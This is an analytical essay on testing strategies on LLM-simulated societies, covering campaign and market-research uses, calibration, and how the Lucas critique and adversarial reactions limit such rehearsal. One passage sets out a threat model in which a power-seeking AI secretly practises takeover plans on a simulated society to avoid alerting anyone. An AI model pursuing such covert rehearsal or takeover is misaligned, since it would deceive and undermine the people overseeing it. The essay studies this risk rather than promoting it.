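# Testing strategies on simulated societies: reflexivity and the Lucas critique

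## Rehearsing a strategy on a simulated society

A simulated society is a computer model of many interacting people or institutions. Programmers now often build one from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a model simulating each person or institution. A campaign, a company, a government or perhaps an AI system can use a simulated society to rehearse a strategy, which means testing and improving it before using it on real people.

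An election campaign might have forty drafts of a message for wavering voters. Its staff describe five thousand voters to a language model, each with an age, a job, a district and a voting history. They show every simulated voter every draft, ask how that voter would now vote, and count the answers. They polish the draft that wins over the most voters, test it again and send it to real households. The numbers are invented, but campaigns already do much of this. Republican strategists preparing for the 2026 midterm elections in the United States used a platform from the company Aaru to create pools of simulated voters, poll them and predict their response to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). They also fed polls and news stories into a second platform, MiroFish, and asked how an event such as the end of the Iran war would change what voters do.

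One objection in principle is that the simulated voters are based on how people behaved before the campaign began. Real voters, and especially the rival campaign, may behave differently once they notice what the campaign is doing. Judging this objection requires knowing what goes into the simulated voters.

### How builders make a population out of a language model

The simulation starts with a persona, a description of one person that is included in the prompt (the text a language model receives before it answers). It can be as short as one line. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) put a line such as "You are a libertarian" before a question about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 after a storm. They varied the new price from $16 to $100 and the persona's politics from socialist to libertarian, and collected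 2,400 answers. The simulated socialists called the increases unfair, the simulated conservatives and libertarians objected less, and larger increases generally drew more disapproval.

Horton and colleagues call a language model in this role *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the calculating agent of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* preferences, information and a budget, and deduces what it will do. With *Homo silicus*, the economist describes these in words and runs the model. Horton and colleagues see reason to expect humanlike behaviour, because developers design the models to respond much as a person would and because the models hold a great deal of social information. Some of it comes from training text in which ordinary people reason about what to buy and how to bargain, and some from published social science, most of which is also in the training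 text. The social science can also mislead researchers, since a model may just repeat a famous result it has memorised. Horton and colleagues recommend simulation mainly for piloting experiments that researchers then confirm on people.

A simulated population needs varied personas, each with traits that are consistent with one another. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with 1,290 possible traits, from age bracket to appetite for risk. In the synthetic records, some traits affect the odds of others. A persona's first language and region change the odds of fluent English, for example, and a rule excludes any native English speaker who speaks no English. Before releasing a set of about a million records, they removed contradictions and duplicates and adjusted the mix towards real demographic statistics.

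Other builders start from real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. To simulate a participant, they put that person's transcript (about 6,500 words on average) into the prompt and told the model to imitate them. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), places these methods on a spectrum. At one end a chatbot invents a persona, and at the other it copies a real individual as a "digital twin". In between is a synthetic population that matches a group's statistics without copying any of its members.

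A simulated society differs from a simulated survey in that its agents affect one another. *Generative Agents* (2023) simulated a small town, Smallville, whose inhabitants had memories and talked to each other, and checked whether news spread and relationships formed among them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) re-created a 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori in South Korea. Its 498 agents, each given the survey record of a real participant, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered the survey again, and then debated for three rounds. The voters in *PoliticalSim* (2026) can respond to an earlier round of voting. With two of the language models, nearly all the agents who switched candidates in single-seat districts did so to avoid wasting a vote on someone who could not win.

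People in a simulated society can react to each other, even shrewdly. The dispute is about whether they also react to the planner as real people would, which their reactions to each other don't establish.

The planner then adds up the answers and compares the results. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) is close to the campaign example. Each agent has a demographic profile, a political stance, a recorded likelihood of voting and a place in a social network. Some agents see no message about voting, some see an informational one, and some see one that mentions their own social contacts. The profiles, the network and the ranking of posts stay the same across the runs, so any difference in simulated turnout has to come from the message. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers in most such studies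 change one thing, run the simulation many times and measure the large-scale effect. A planner who is rehearsing a strategy then keeps the version with the best score.

### What "calibrated on past behaviour" means

To calibrate a simulation is to adjust it until its output matches records of what real people said or did. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gives an unusually explicit example. Imam took more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 European countries, each of them the way one group (women over 60 in one country, say) answered one question. For a question *q* and a group *g*, the model receives a reference distribution *p*₀, normally the national result, and estimates how far the group departs from it:

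*p̂* = *F*(*g*, *q*, *p*₀)

Training pushes the estimate *p̂* towards the group's published distribution *p*. The error measure is half the sum of the absolute differences over the *K* possible answers:

½ (|*p*₁ − *p̂*₁| + … + |*p*ₖ − *p̂*ₖ|)

The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's results to match the real ones. If 50% of a country's under-30s favour a road toll and the model predicts 53%, the error is 0.03.

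Imam, whose company sells a simulation platform that uses the model, then used it to predict how riders would respond to an upcoming closure of a metro section for several months. In a transport simulation, 1,425 affected riders represented about 28,300 residents. A conventional rule of thumb, that use falls by 0.5% for every 1% increase in travel time, predicted that 9.3% of riders would change their behaviour. Given that rule as a reference, the model predicted 11.8%, with riders under 40 changing more than older ones. Without the rule, it predicted 45%, almost regardless of the length of the delay.

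The model had matched a great many past answers, but it still could not accurately predict the size of a response to a new event until someone supplied an outside estimate. A likely reason, which Imam lists among the paper's limitations, is that the training data are mostly survey answers rather than responses to interventions. In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about the method overall, but they list accuracy outside familiar settings among five challenges that it has yet to meet. Calibration shows that a simulation fits the conditions under which people gave their past answers, but the simulation may no longer fit once a new strategy changes those conditions.

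### Who rehearses, and why the question reaches AI takeover

Much of the commercial money is in market research. The start-up Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*), and the pharmacy chain CVS had already used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile relies on long interviews, whereas Aaru assembles its populations quickly from public and licensed data, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026, *AI模拟赛道升温*). At a Harvard event covered in *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* (Pazzanese, 2026), a Democratic and a Republican strategist both expected AI to transform how political campaigns test and target messages, with "synthetic" cohorts standing in for voters who are hard to reach by phone.

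The use of simulated societies in public policy is mostly at the research stage. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how Canadian adults with different skills judge the national AI strategy, and cites earlier simulations of a universal basic income, of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy and of states' diplomatic positions. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, expect governments to adopt the method slowly and are more worried about who else will adopt it. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could improve the evacuation plan, or show an attacker where to do the most harm. A model of how immigrants respond to enforcement could help a government design services for them or find the most effective way to drive them out. *IO Factory* (2026), a tool built for studying influence campaigns, already lets researchers design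 and vary whole campaigns on artificial populations.

The planner could also be an AI system seeking power. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, an essay on the site Cold Takes, argues that if companies race to train ever more powerful models with human feedback as the main guide, the likely result is a takeover by AI systems, possibly through a violent uprising or a coup. Such a system would need plans that work on people and their governments, and it might get only one attempt, because a failed one would put everybody on guard. If it could practise on a good enough copy of society, it could find the flaws in its plans without alerting anyone. Steven Adler's *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes a tabletop exercise in which he played the AI system through half-hour rounds that each stood for a few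 months. He remarks that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would devise. He also had only one group of human players to try them on, whereas a system with a simulated society could run the game thousands of times.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social systems are reflexive, meaning that beliefs, forecasts and plans about them can change how they behave. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has no effect on the moon, but people can hear a prediction about themselves and respond to it.

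In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek legend whose father brought a prophecy about by trying to escape it. In the late 1940s, the sociologist Robert Merton had given the best-known account of predictions that bring themselves about, which he called "self-fulfilling prophecies". In his example, a false rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, the bank does not hold enough cash to pay them all, and it fails. A self-defeating prophecy is the opposite, a forecast that would have come true had nobody heard it. If everyone believes a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day, and the fall comes early. Similarly, a grim projection for an epidemic keeps people at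 home, and the epidemic turns out milder.

Popper's investors and Merton's depositors react to something they have been told. Discussions of reflexivity often conflate this reaction with two others, and the differences matter a lot for a planner who rehearses in secret.

People may react to a published forecast, including results from simulated populations that reach the news. In March 2026, Axios cited a figure showing that most people trust their doctors and nurses, without at first disclosing that it came from Aaru's simulated respondents (New Statesman, 2026). If readers then trusted doctors a little more because most people apparently do, they would be reacting to a forecast. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she fears a loop in which leaders ask an AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public.

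People also adjust to a new policy even when they have seen no forecast. When the metro closes, riders find the replacement buses full and leave home earlier, an employer moves the start of a shift, and a few tenants look for a flat on another line. None of them means to harm the transit authority, and some of what they do may help it. Imam's simulation does not feed the riders' changed behaviour back into crowding and travel times. Economists know this problem best from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy cannot show the effects of another.

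Finally, opponents counter an attack. A rival campaign that sees the winning message will look for the most damaging reply, and a government that detects a foreign influence operation will try to shut it down. This adversarial adaptation is harder to plan for than ordinary adjustment. Commuters may upset a plan by doing what suits them, but an opponent searches for the response that will upset it most, which may be one that nobody has had a reason to make before.

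Unless a secret rehearsal leaks, nobody can react to its forecast, so Popper's and Merton's examples do not apply to it directly. It is still vulnerable to adjustment and adversarial adaptation, because both are reactions to the strategy itself, which must become at least partly visible to have effects.

Two other objections to rehearsal are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that the simulation may be inaccurate. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, including too little variety in the answers and exaggerated effects of experimental treatments. The second is that a planner who tries thousands of versions may end up with one that scores well because of the simulation's errors. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), for example, faces this risk because it trains models to persuade simulated listeners, who may not respond as real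 ones do. Better data and more careful testing would ease both problems, but the objection from reflexivity would remain even if the planner had a perfect record of how everyone behaved before the strategy began.

One view is that a planner cannot use a society simulated from past behaviour to learn how the real one will respond to a new strategy, because the strategy changes the behaviour that the simulation copied. Another view is that this problem affects only simulations of habits, and that agents with the right motives and information will work out new responses when their circumstances change, much as people do. The planner may also be able to manage without the prediction, since some plans work whatever the reaction, finish before it arrives, or leave room to change course when it does.

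## The case that rehearsal undermines itself

Economists rehearsed policies in simulation long before language models could simulate voters. In the 1960s and early 1970s, they estimated large systems of equations from past data, ran them forward under alternative government policies and compared the results. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the policies' actual effects.

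Lucas's critique would apply even if the equations described the economy perfectly on the day before a new policy began. The correct equations would be different afterwards, because people would have changed how they make decisions.

### Why the equations change

The models that Lucas criticised had this general form:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *e*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the state of the economy in period *t* (output, employment, prices), *x*ₜ stands for outside forces, including government policy, and *e*ₜ is a random shock. The symbol *θ* stands for numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists put a planned sequence of *x* into the equation and simulate the years ahead, holding *θ* fixed.

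But *θ* summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A household will spend most of an extra dollar if rises in its income have usually been permanent, but will save more of it if they have usually been one-off bonuses. A government that starts sending out one-off rebates therefore changes how long households expect a rise in income to last, and so changes the share they spend. Anyone who holds *θ* fixed assumes that people's expectations stay the same when the policy changes.

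Lucas proposed a pair of equations instead:

*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, *λ*, *η*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*(*λ*), *e*ₜ)

The new symbol *λ* describes the policy rule, such as how sharply taxes fall in a recession, and *η*ₜ is a random departure from that rule. A change of policy is a change in *λ*. It affects the economy directly, through *x*, and indirectly, through *θ*(*λ*), as people adjust to the new rule. A simulation with a fixed *θ* includes only the direct effect.

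Little of this was new, as Lucas admitted. Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, compared a statistical regularity to the link between a car's throttle and its top speed. A driver can measure that link accurately on a flat, dry road, but it fails as soon as some working part of the car changes. Haavelmo took the idea that some relationships survive such changes better than others from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. According to Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Jacob Marschak showed in 1953 how to forecast the effect of an untried tax, provided that one knew the supply and demand behind past prices. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers it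 slightly more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, which allows for a solution if economists can model the reasons behind people's behaviour.

### Why good forecasts don't help

The natural reply in 1976 was that the models forecast well. That would be a strong reply if *θ* were fixed, because a model that accurately predicted the next quarter would then also reliably predict a policy's long-run effects.

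Lucas agreed that the forecasts were good, and looked at how the forecasters produced them. They made little use of data from before 1947, although with a fixed *θ* the extreme years of the Depression and the war should have been especially informative. They re-estimated their equations often. When an equation had predicted too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error. These are sensible habits for someone who is tracking a moving target. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently described such a target mathematically:

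*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *ζ*ₜ₊₁

Each period, *θ* takes a small random step *ζ*. A forecaster who updates every quarter is never more than a step or so behind, so the forecasts are good. Without updates, the variance of the accumulated steps after *n* periods is *n* times the variance of one step, so it grows without limit. A model can therefore forecast next quarter very well and still be worthless for comparing two policies over the long run.

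Lucas also suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to policy, though the evidence for this is mixed. If he was right, the error in a policy simulation is worse than random, because it depends on the policy the planner is changing.

### A tax credit that works better than predicted

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. The best available estimates of its effect, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see that it is temporary and hurry to buy while it lasts.

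This example uses a $100 machine and a 10% credit. In Lucas's figures, capital costs a firm 14% a year (*r* = 0.14) and machines lose 15% of their value a year (*δ* = 0.15). The example leaves out the profits tax because it scales all the effects below equally.

With no credit, a year's use of the machine costs the firm $29, of which $14 is the cost of capital and $15 is lost value. With a permanent credit, new machines always cost $90 and old ones lose value in proportion, so a year's use costs $26.10. The standard estimate is based on this saving of $2.90.

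Now suppose the credit is available this year but not next year. The firm pays $90, which comes to $102.60 by the end of the year with the cost of capital. New machines then cost $100 again, so the firm's year-old machine is worth $85, and the year's use has cost only $17.60.

Expectations also matter in years without a credit. A firm that is sure the credit will return next year knows that a machine bought today at full price will soon compete with subsidised ones and be worth $76.50 in a year. A year's use would therefore cost $114 − $76.50 = $37.50, so the firm waits. When the credit arrives, the cost drops to $17.60. This drop of $19.90 is nearly seven times the $2.90 in the standard estimate.

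In general, let *q* be the chance that an absent credit returns next year, and *p* the chance that a present one continues. The effect of switching the credit on is then proportional to 1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*).

| What firms expect | *q* | *p* | Calculation | Ratio to the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent credit | 0 | 1 | 1.14 − 0.85 = 0.29 | 1 |
| A credit every other year | 1 | 0 | 1.14 + 0.85 = 1.99 | 1.99 / 0.29 ≈ 6.9 |
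| A one-year credit after five years without, on average | 0.2 | 0 | 1.14 + 0.17 = 1.31 | 1.31 / 0.29 ≈ 4.5 |

The last row is Lucas's more realistic case. The exact ratios depend on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more gradual adjustment to lower them somewhat. The ratios also describe an economy in which firms already know how the government introduces and withdraws the credit. Firms had never seen such a policy when the first American credit began in 1962, so Lucas thought it difficult or perhaps impossible to work out what rule they believed the government was following.

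The credit stimulates far more investment than the model predicts, so the error here is in the planner's favour. The Lucas critique therefore does not imply that plans fail. A planner who relies on the old *θ* may be wrong by a factor of four or more, and can't tell from the old data whether the prediction is too high or too low.

### A trade-off that disappears when used

The Phillips curve is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many economists took it to mean that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

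Lucas explained the pattern by what sellers can't see. A baker notices that the price of bread has gone up. If customers want more bread, it pays to bake more. If all prices are rising together, it doesn't. The baker can't yet tell which it is, and so bakes a little more. Across the whole economy, output rises above its normal level when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

output gap = *s* × (inflation − expected inflation)

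The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and *s* measures how strongly sellers respond. Say that *s* is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so that sellers expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. In a year with none, it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years gets a neat upward line:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

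According to this line, a government that holds inflation at 6% will keep output 2% above normal permanently. But the "− 1" is *s* times the 2% inflation that sellers had come to expect. Once they expect 6%, it becomes "− 3", and 6% inflation no longer raises output above normal. The old data don't show this, because average inflation never changed while economists were collecting them.

The government might try to stay ahead of expectations by making inflation erratic, but that weakens the response. Bakers learn that a higher price for bread usually reflects a general rise in prices, so they react to it less. In the model, *s* is proportional to *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of prices between markets and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If *τ*² is 1 and *σ*² goes from 1 to 3, the fraction falls from a half to a quarter.

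*The Lucas Critique Revisited*, a post on the economist David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, objects that the example assumes an economy with only one good, where the only thing that can go wrong is that sellers misjudge the general price level. Glasner argues that showing inflation has no lasting effect under those conditions is like drawing an equilateral triangle to prove that all triangles have equal sides. The objection is fair against the conclusion that inflation can never raise output for long. It is weaker against the warning that a relationship can fit the past perfectly and still fail when a government relies on it, because one example is enough to show that this can happen. Evidence is needed to establish how often such relationships fail, and how badly.

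### Policies that depend on fooling people

The most important passage for manipulation is an aside in Lucas's discussion of household spending. He imagines a consumer whose spending follows a weighted average of past income. A statistician who has found this formula will predict that a permanent income supplement raises spending gradually, as the average rises. But a consumer who knows that the supplement is permanent raises spending at once. An economist who understands that the consumer was averaging past income to estimate how much of their income would last can correct the forecast.

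Another economist, Franklin Fisher, had pointed out that a government may still fool all of the people some of the time. Lucas agreed but denied that this rescued the formula. The better theory lets an economist work out how people will respond to a policy they understand. When the policy involves deliberate "fooling", it is unclear how to apply even that theory, and Lucas concluded that the response is impossible to forecast.

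Manipulation generally relies on people misunderstanding what is happening. Imagine a campaign that secretly pays popular local figures to praise its candidate. If no one suspects anything, voters should respond much as they do to sincere praise, so past data on sincere praise may be a fair guide. If everyone knew, they would treat the praise as advertising, and there are data on advertising too. Between these two cases, a few people have doubts, a journalist starts asking questions, and some voters begin to distrust local figures whom nobody has paid. The outcome then depends on who notices, how soon, and what they conclude, and neither set of data contains that information.

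Manipulation can still work, sometimes fooling people for years, but the planner no longer has a basis for predicting how well it will work or for how long. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what the policy is. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", which a manipulator cannot do.

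### The same argument for a simulated society

Lucas wrote about households and firms, not simulated societies, but his terms are easy to apply to them, as the example of an election campaign shows.

| Symbol | In a model of the economy | In a simulated electorate |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | Output, employment, prices | Voting intentions, turnout, what people talk about |
| *x* | Taxes and public spending | The campaign's messages and advertisements |
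| *θ* | Coefficients estimated from past data | The language model's learned weights, the personas, any calibration to past surveys |
| *e* | Random shocks | Unexpected news, chance variation in the answers |
| *λ* | The rule that policy follows | How campaigns behave, as voters have come to know it |

When planners rehearse, they hold everything in the *θ* row fixed, try many values of *x* and keep the best. But real voters respond with *θ*(*λ*), so if the winning message belongs to a new way of campaigning, they may come to read all messages differently. The message's score would still reflect how voters read messages before the change.

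Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, follow this recipe almost exactly. They had a language model play ten residents of the United Arab Emirates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Given a date and the strictness of the rules on a scale from 0 to 100, each simulated resident produced probabilities of going to work, taking public transport and so on. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each of six kinds of activity, to convert the probabilities into the movements that Google had recorded between April 2020 and March 2021. They even call the slopes and intercepts of these lines *θ*. Without this calibration, the average error was three times as large. On data from October 2021 onwards, the simulation's average error was about 21% lower than that of a standard statistical model.

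Next they kept *θ* fixed and changed the policy. For 15 April 2020, when the strictness of the rules was 90, the simulation had 93% of people staying at home. At a strictness of 60 the figure was 73%, and at 100 it was 95%. Koaik and colleagues checked that stricter rules produced more compliance, with diminishing gains, and they note that such results are not estimates of cause and effect. If the government had relaxed its rules at the height of the pandemic, residents might have concluded that the danger was over, or that nobody was in charge any more. A *θ* fitted to the policy that the government actually followed need not reflect either reaction. The simulation is a demonstration of a method with ten personas, but the same objection would apply with ten million.

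The old confusion between forecasting and policy evaluation has also returned. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares chief financial officers with "digital twins" built on a language model. The twins' scores helped predict the real executives' survey answers, though only weakly for executives with no earlier answers to draw on. *CFOs Meet LLMs* warns that the model may have absorbed historical regularities that break down in "structurally novel regimes". In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) complain that researchers judge simulations by how well they reproduce a known pattern and then use them to test interventions, as though matching the pattern showed that the causes were right. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers as well as a person does. Hardly anyone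 multiplies that way, so someone who studied the sticks would learn nothing about the mistakes a tired person makes.

An automated search adds to the problem. *PolicySim* (2026) trains simulated users on data from a social media platform, then uses an algorithm to look for the interventions that work best on them. If the best score lies outside the range of what the platform has tried, such a search will tend to go there, where the data provide the least evidence about how people would respond.

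Simulated people have one advantage over the economic equations that Lucas criticised in 1976. They read a description of the new policy before they answer, so their behaviour can change in ways that no programmer specified. Defenders of the method take this as a sign that language models can simulate people's motives as well as their habits, which is what Lucas recommended for economic models.

### When the other side wants the plan to fail

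Nobody has ever robbed the United States gold depository at Fort Knox, so its records show no relationship between the number of guards and the number of robberies. An analyst who trusted those records would remove the guards. Simulated thieves calibrated on the same records would still leave the gold alone, but real thieves stay away because of the guards and would reconsider once the guards were gone.

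Economists use this example to teach the Lucas critique, but unlike the firms in the tax example, the thieves are opponents who gain only what the depository loses. Adding such opponents takes the argument beyond Lucas and changes more than the size of the error.

For one thing, the error now has a direction. Let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the planner's payoff from strategy *s* when the opponent does *a*, and let *a*₀ be what opponents did in the past. The planner finds the strategy *s*\* that does best against *a*₀ and expects to get *U*(*s*\*, *a*₀). An opponent with directly opposed interests looks for the action that makes the payoff as small as possible. Since the opponent can still do *a*₀ if nothing better turns up,

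minₐ *U*(*s*\*, *a*) ≤ *U*(*s*\*, *a*₀)

and the rehearsed score is the most that the planner can get. Say that a campaign rehearses an attack on its rival's record on hospital closures, and gains three points in a simulation where the rival keeps quiet, as rivals usually have. The real rival may keep quiet too. But if the rival holds a damaging story about the campaign's own candidate and releases it in reply, the campaign might lose a point instead. The tax credit could turn out several times better than predicted. In a pure conflict with a competent opponent who sees what is happening, there are no such pleasant surprises. Real opponents are often slow, badly informed or divided, and their interests are seldom exactly opposed to the planner's, so the inequality is better read as a bias than as a law.

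Opponents can also change the rules. In the economic version, *θ* changes while the function *F* and the list of things people can do stay the same. A government under attack can ban a kind of advertisement, postpone a vote, take over a company or cut the power to a data centre. Correcting coefficients can't fix a simulation that lacks these moves, because the relevant variable is missing. Haavelmo described a milder version of this problem. He showed that if one equation in a system is replaced, the others still hold, but any relationship derived by combining equations may break. Much of what a simulated society learns from records of outcomes is likely to consist of such derived relationships.

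*LLM Economist* (2025) tries to build rule changes into the simulation, which most simulations leave out. Simulated people with incomes drawn from census statistics live under a tax system and vote from time to time on who should run it. The paper argues that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve along with the economy. But the simulated voters choose among candidates in an election that the designers set up, and a real opponent might refuse to accept the election. It also remains to be shown that the simulated voters would change the rules when real ones would.

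Finally, openness is not a useful way to make opponents more predictable. Citizens who understand a tax credit respond to it more predictably, which may make the policy work better, but an opponent who understands an attack may respond more predictably by defeating it. If the planner keeps the plan secret, the opponent's response depends on when and how the secret comes out, a situation Lucas thought impossible to forecast. The opponent can also hide what it knows. A government that suspects someone is probing it may carry on as usual for a while, so that the planner's newest data are the most misleading.

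### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument applies only if people's reaction depends on the strategy. Where they would do the same whatever the planner did, old records remain a good guide. According to *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the problem arises because people notice that policy is departing systematically from its usual pattern, and simulations based on past data remain of interest when the departures are small and brief. The problem is probably minor for a campaign that changes the headline on a leaflet, and much greater for one that floods a district with messages from invented neighbours. However, the planner may not know in advance which changes people will notice, and a simulation of people who have never had reason to be suspicious is a poor way to find out.

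The policy must also have no close precedent. If it has been tried before, and economists can adjust for what else has changed, Heckman calls forecasting its effects a "table look-up exercise", because the data already include people's reaction to it. Forecasting the effects of a new policy requires some link to past experience. Marschak's untried tax had one, because it would raise the price that buyers pay, and prices had gone up and down before for other reasons. Random taxes in an economy that had only had stable ones would have no such link, and Heckman considers an empirical forecast of their effects intractable. Language models may have precedents even for a trick that is new to its victims, because their training text covers a vast number of past frauds, propaganda campaigns and coups. Precedents involving opponents go out of date, however, because a government that has been fooled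 once will be watching for the same trick.

The reaction also has to come before the plan is complete. A burglar who is gone before the police arrive doesn't need to predict what they will do. Economists made a similar argument in the 1970s, hoping that *θ* would change slowly enough for their simulations to hold for the next few quarters. Lucas called this hope "both false and misleading". Some policies change behaviour immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households keep up their spending while their take-home pay falls, so the share of it that they spend jumps. Slow reactions matter too if the planner cares about what happens later. The economists' models had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worse trade-off between inflation and unemployment that followed. Similarly, a campaign may be able to ignore anger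 that arrives months after polling day, unless it means to stay in power.

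## The reply that motives can be simulated, not only habits

Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy if the government changed its rules openly and people understood the change. They would have to work out people's new habits from structural parameters instead of treating habits as fixed. Structural parameters are things that a change of policy leaves alone, such as what people want and what their circumstances allow them to do. For example, a single preference for steady spending explains why households treat one-off bonuses and permanent raises differently.

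Defenders of simulated societies can argue that language-model agents already simulate motives, because each agent chooses what to do based on the goals and information in its prompt.

### Re-running an old model with new expectations

Economists tried the remedy within a few years, on models of the kind Lucas had criticised. In *Rational Expectations Forecasts From Nonrational Models*, Anderson (1978) re-ran versions of two existing models, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the other known as the Federal Reserve-MIT-Penn model. Anderson assumed that people form their expectations rationally, which means that they expect, on average, what the model itself predicts under the new policy.

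The earlier Phillips curve, in which the output gap is 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), illustrates the idea. Suppose the government permanently raises inflation from its usual 2% to 6%. An old-style model might contain a second equation, estimated from past data, in which people correct a quarter of the error in their expected inflation each year. The re-run replaces only this second equation.

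| Year | Expected inflation, old equation | Output gap | Expected inflation, re-run | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.5% | 6% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75% | 1.1% | 6% | 0 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 6% | 0 |

In the old version, the extra output eventually adds up to 8% of a year's production. The re-run produces no extra output, although the curve is the same.

The real models behaved rather like this. With rational expectations, the choice among certain policy rules no longer affected output in the St. Louis model, the same neutrality found in small theoretical models, according to the working paper *"Rational" Forecasts from "Nonrational" Models* (1977). Anderson compared different constant rates of money growth in both models and concluded that Lucas's problem may be very large in practice. Because these results compare one simulation with another, they show how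 much the assumption about expectations matters, but not which assumption real people satisfy. The method also keeps every other coefficient from the old data, including the 0.5, which would shrink if inflation became erratic.

Many Keynesian economists agreed that the problem was real but disliked this solution. Franco Modigliani doubted that the public knows what faster money growth means. Lawrence Klein, who had built several of the large models, wanted to survey people about what they expected and put their answers into the equations. A language-model agent might satisfy both economists. It doesn't have to know the true model of the economy, because a programmer can tell it only what a shopkeeper would have heard.

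### Agents that have goals

Horton and colleagues argue that language-model agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulated agents, because they can reason about a changed environment, while the older ones followed hard-coded rules. They recommend writing economic theory into the prompt. In one experiment, they told some agents to care only about the total payoff, some about equality and some about their own payoff. They found a mix of these agents that matched how people divide money in simple games, then used the same mix in games where a second player could respond. It predicted human choices in those games far better than agents without stated goals did. An agent told to care about equality can also play a three-player game, to which an equation fitted to two-player games can't be applied.

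Their hiring experiment comes closer to a change of policy. An agent in the role of an employer chooses between two dishwashers. The novice asks for $13 an hour and the experienced one for between $12 and $17. A minimum wage then raises every lower bid to $15. If the experienced worker had asked for $15, hiring the novice would have saved $2 an hour before the minimum wage but saves nothing after it. Across 43 language models, the minimum wage led the agents to hire workers with about one more month of experience on average, or about three more months when the prompt also mentioned that the typical wage was $12. Real employers in an earlier field experiment had also shifted toward more experienced workers.

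Nobody programmed that shift, which is what a defender of the method would hope to see. But it is an easy case, because the agents saw only the new bids and never learned of the minimum wage. They had to respond to prices, and training text contains many examples of people doing that. Manipulation is different because it works on people's beliefs about who is talking to them and why.

Even so, an agent can take in such beliefs. In the example of the campaign that secretly pays local figures to praise its candidate, the programmer can tell a simulated voter that she trusts her baker, wants the local hospital to stay open, and has heard a rumour that some of the praise is paid for. The programmer can then ask what she thinks of the baker's kind words about the candidate. Unlike a coefficient from past surveys, the agent can take the rumour into account.

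### Past behaviour includes past changes of behaviour

Lucas asked economists to estimate *θ*(*λ*), the function that relates people's behaviour to the policy rule. An economist with the records of one country under one policy has only one point on that function. A language model's training text covers thousands of years and most of the world's governments, so it may contain many points.

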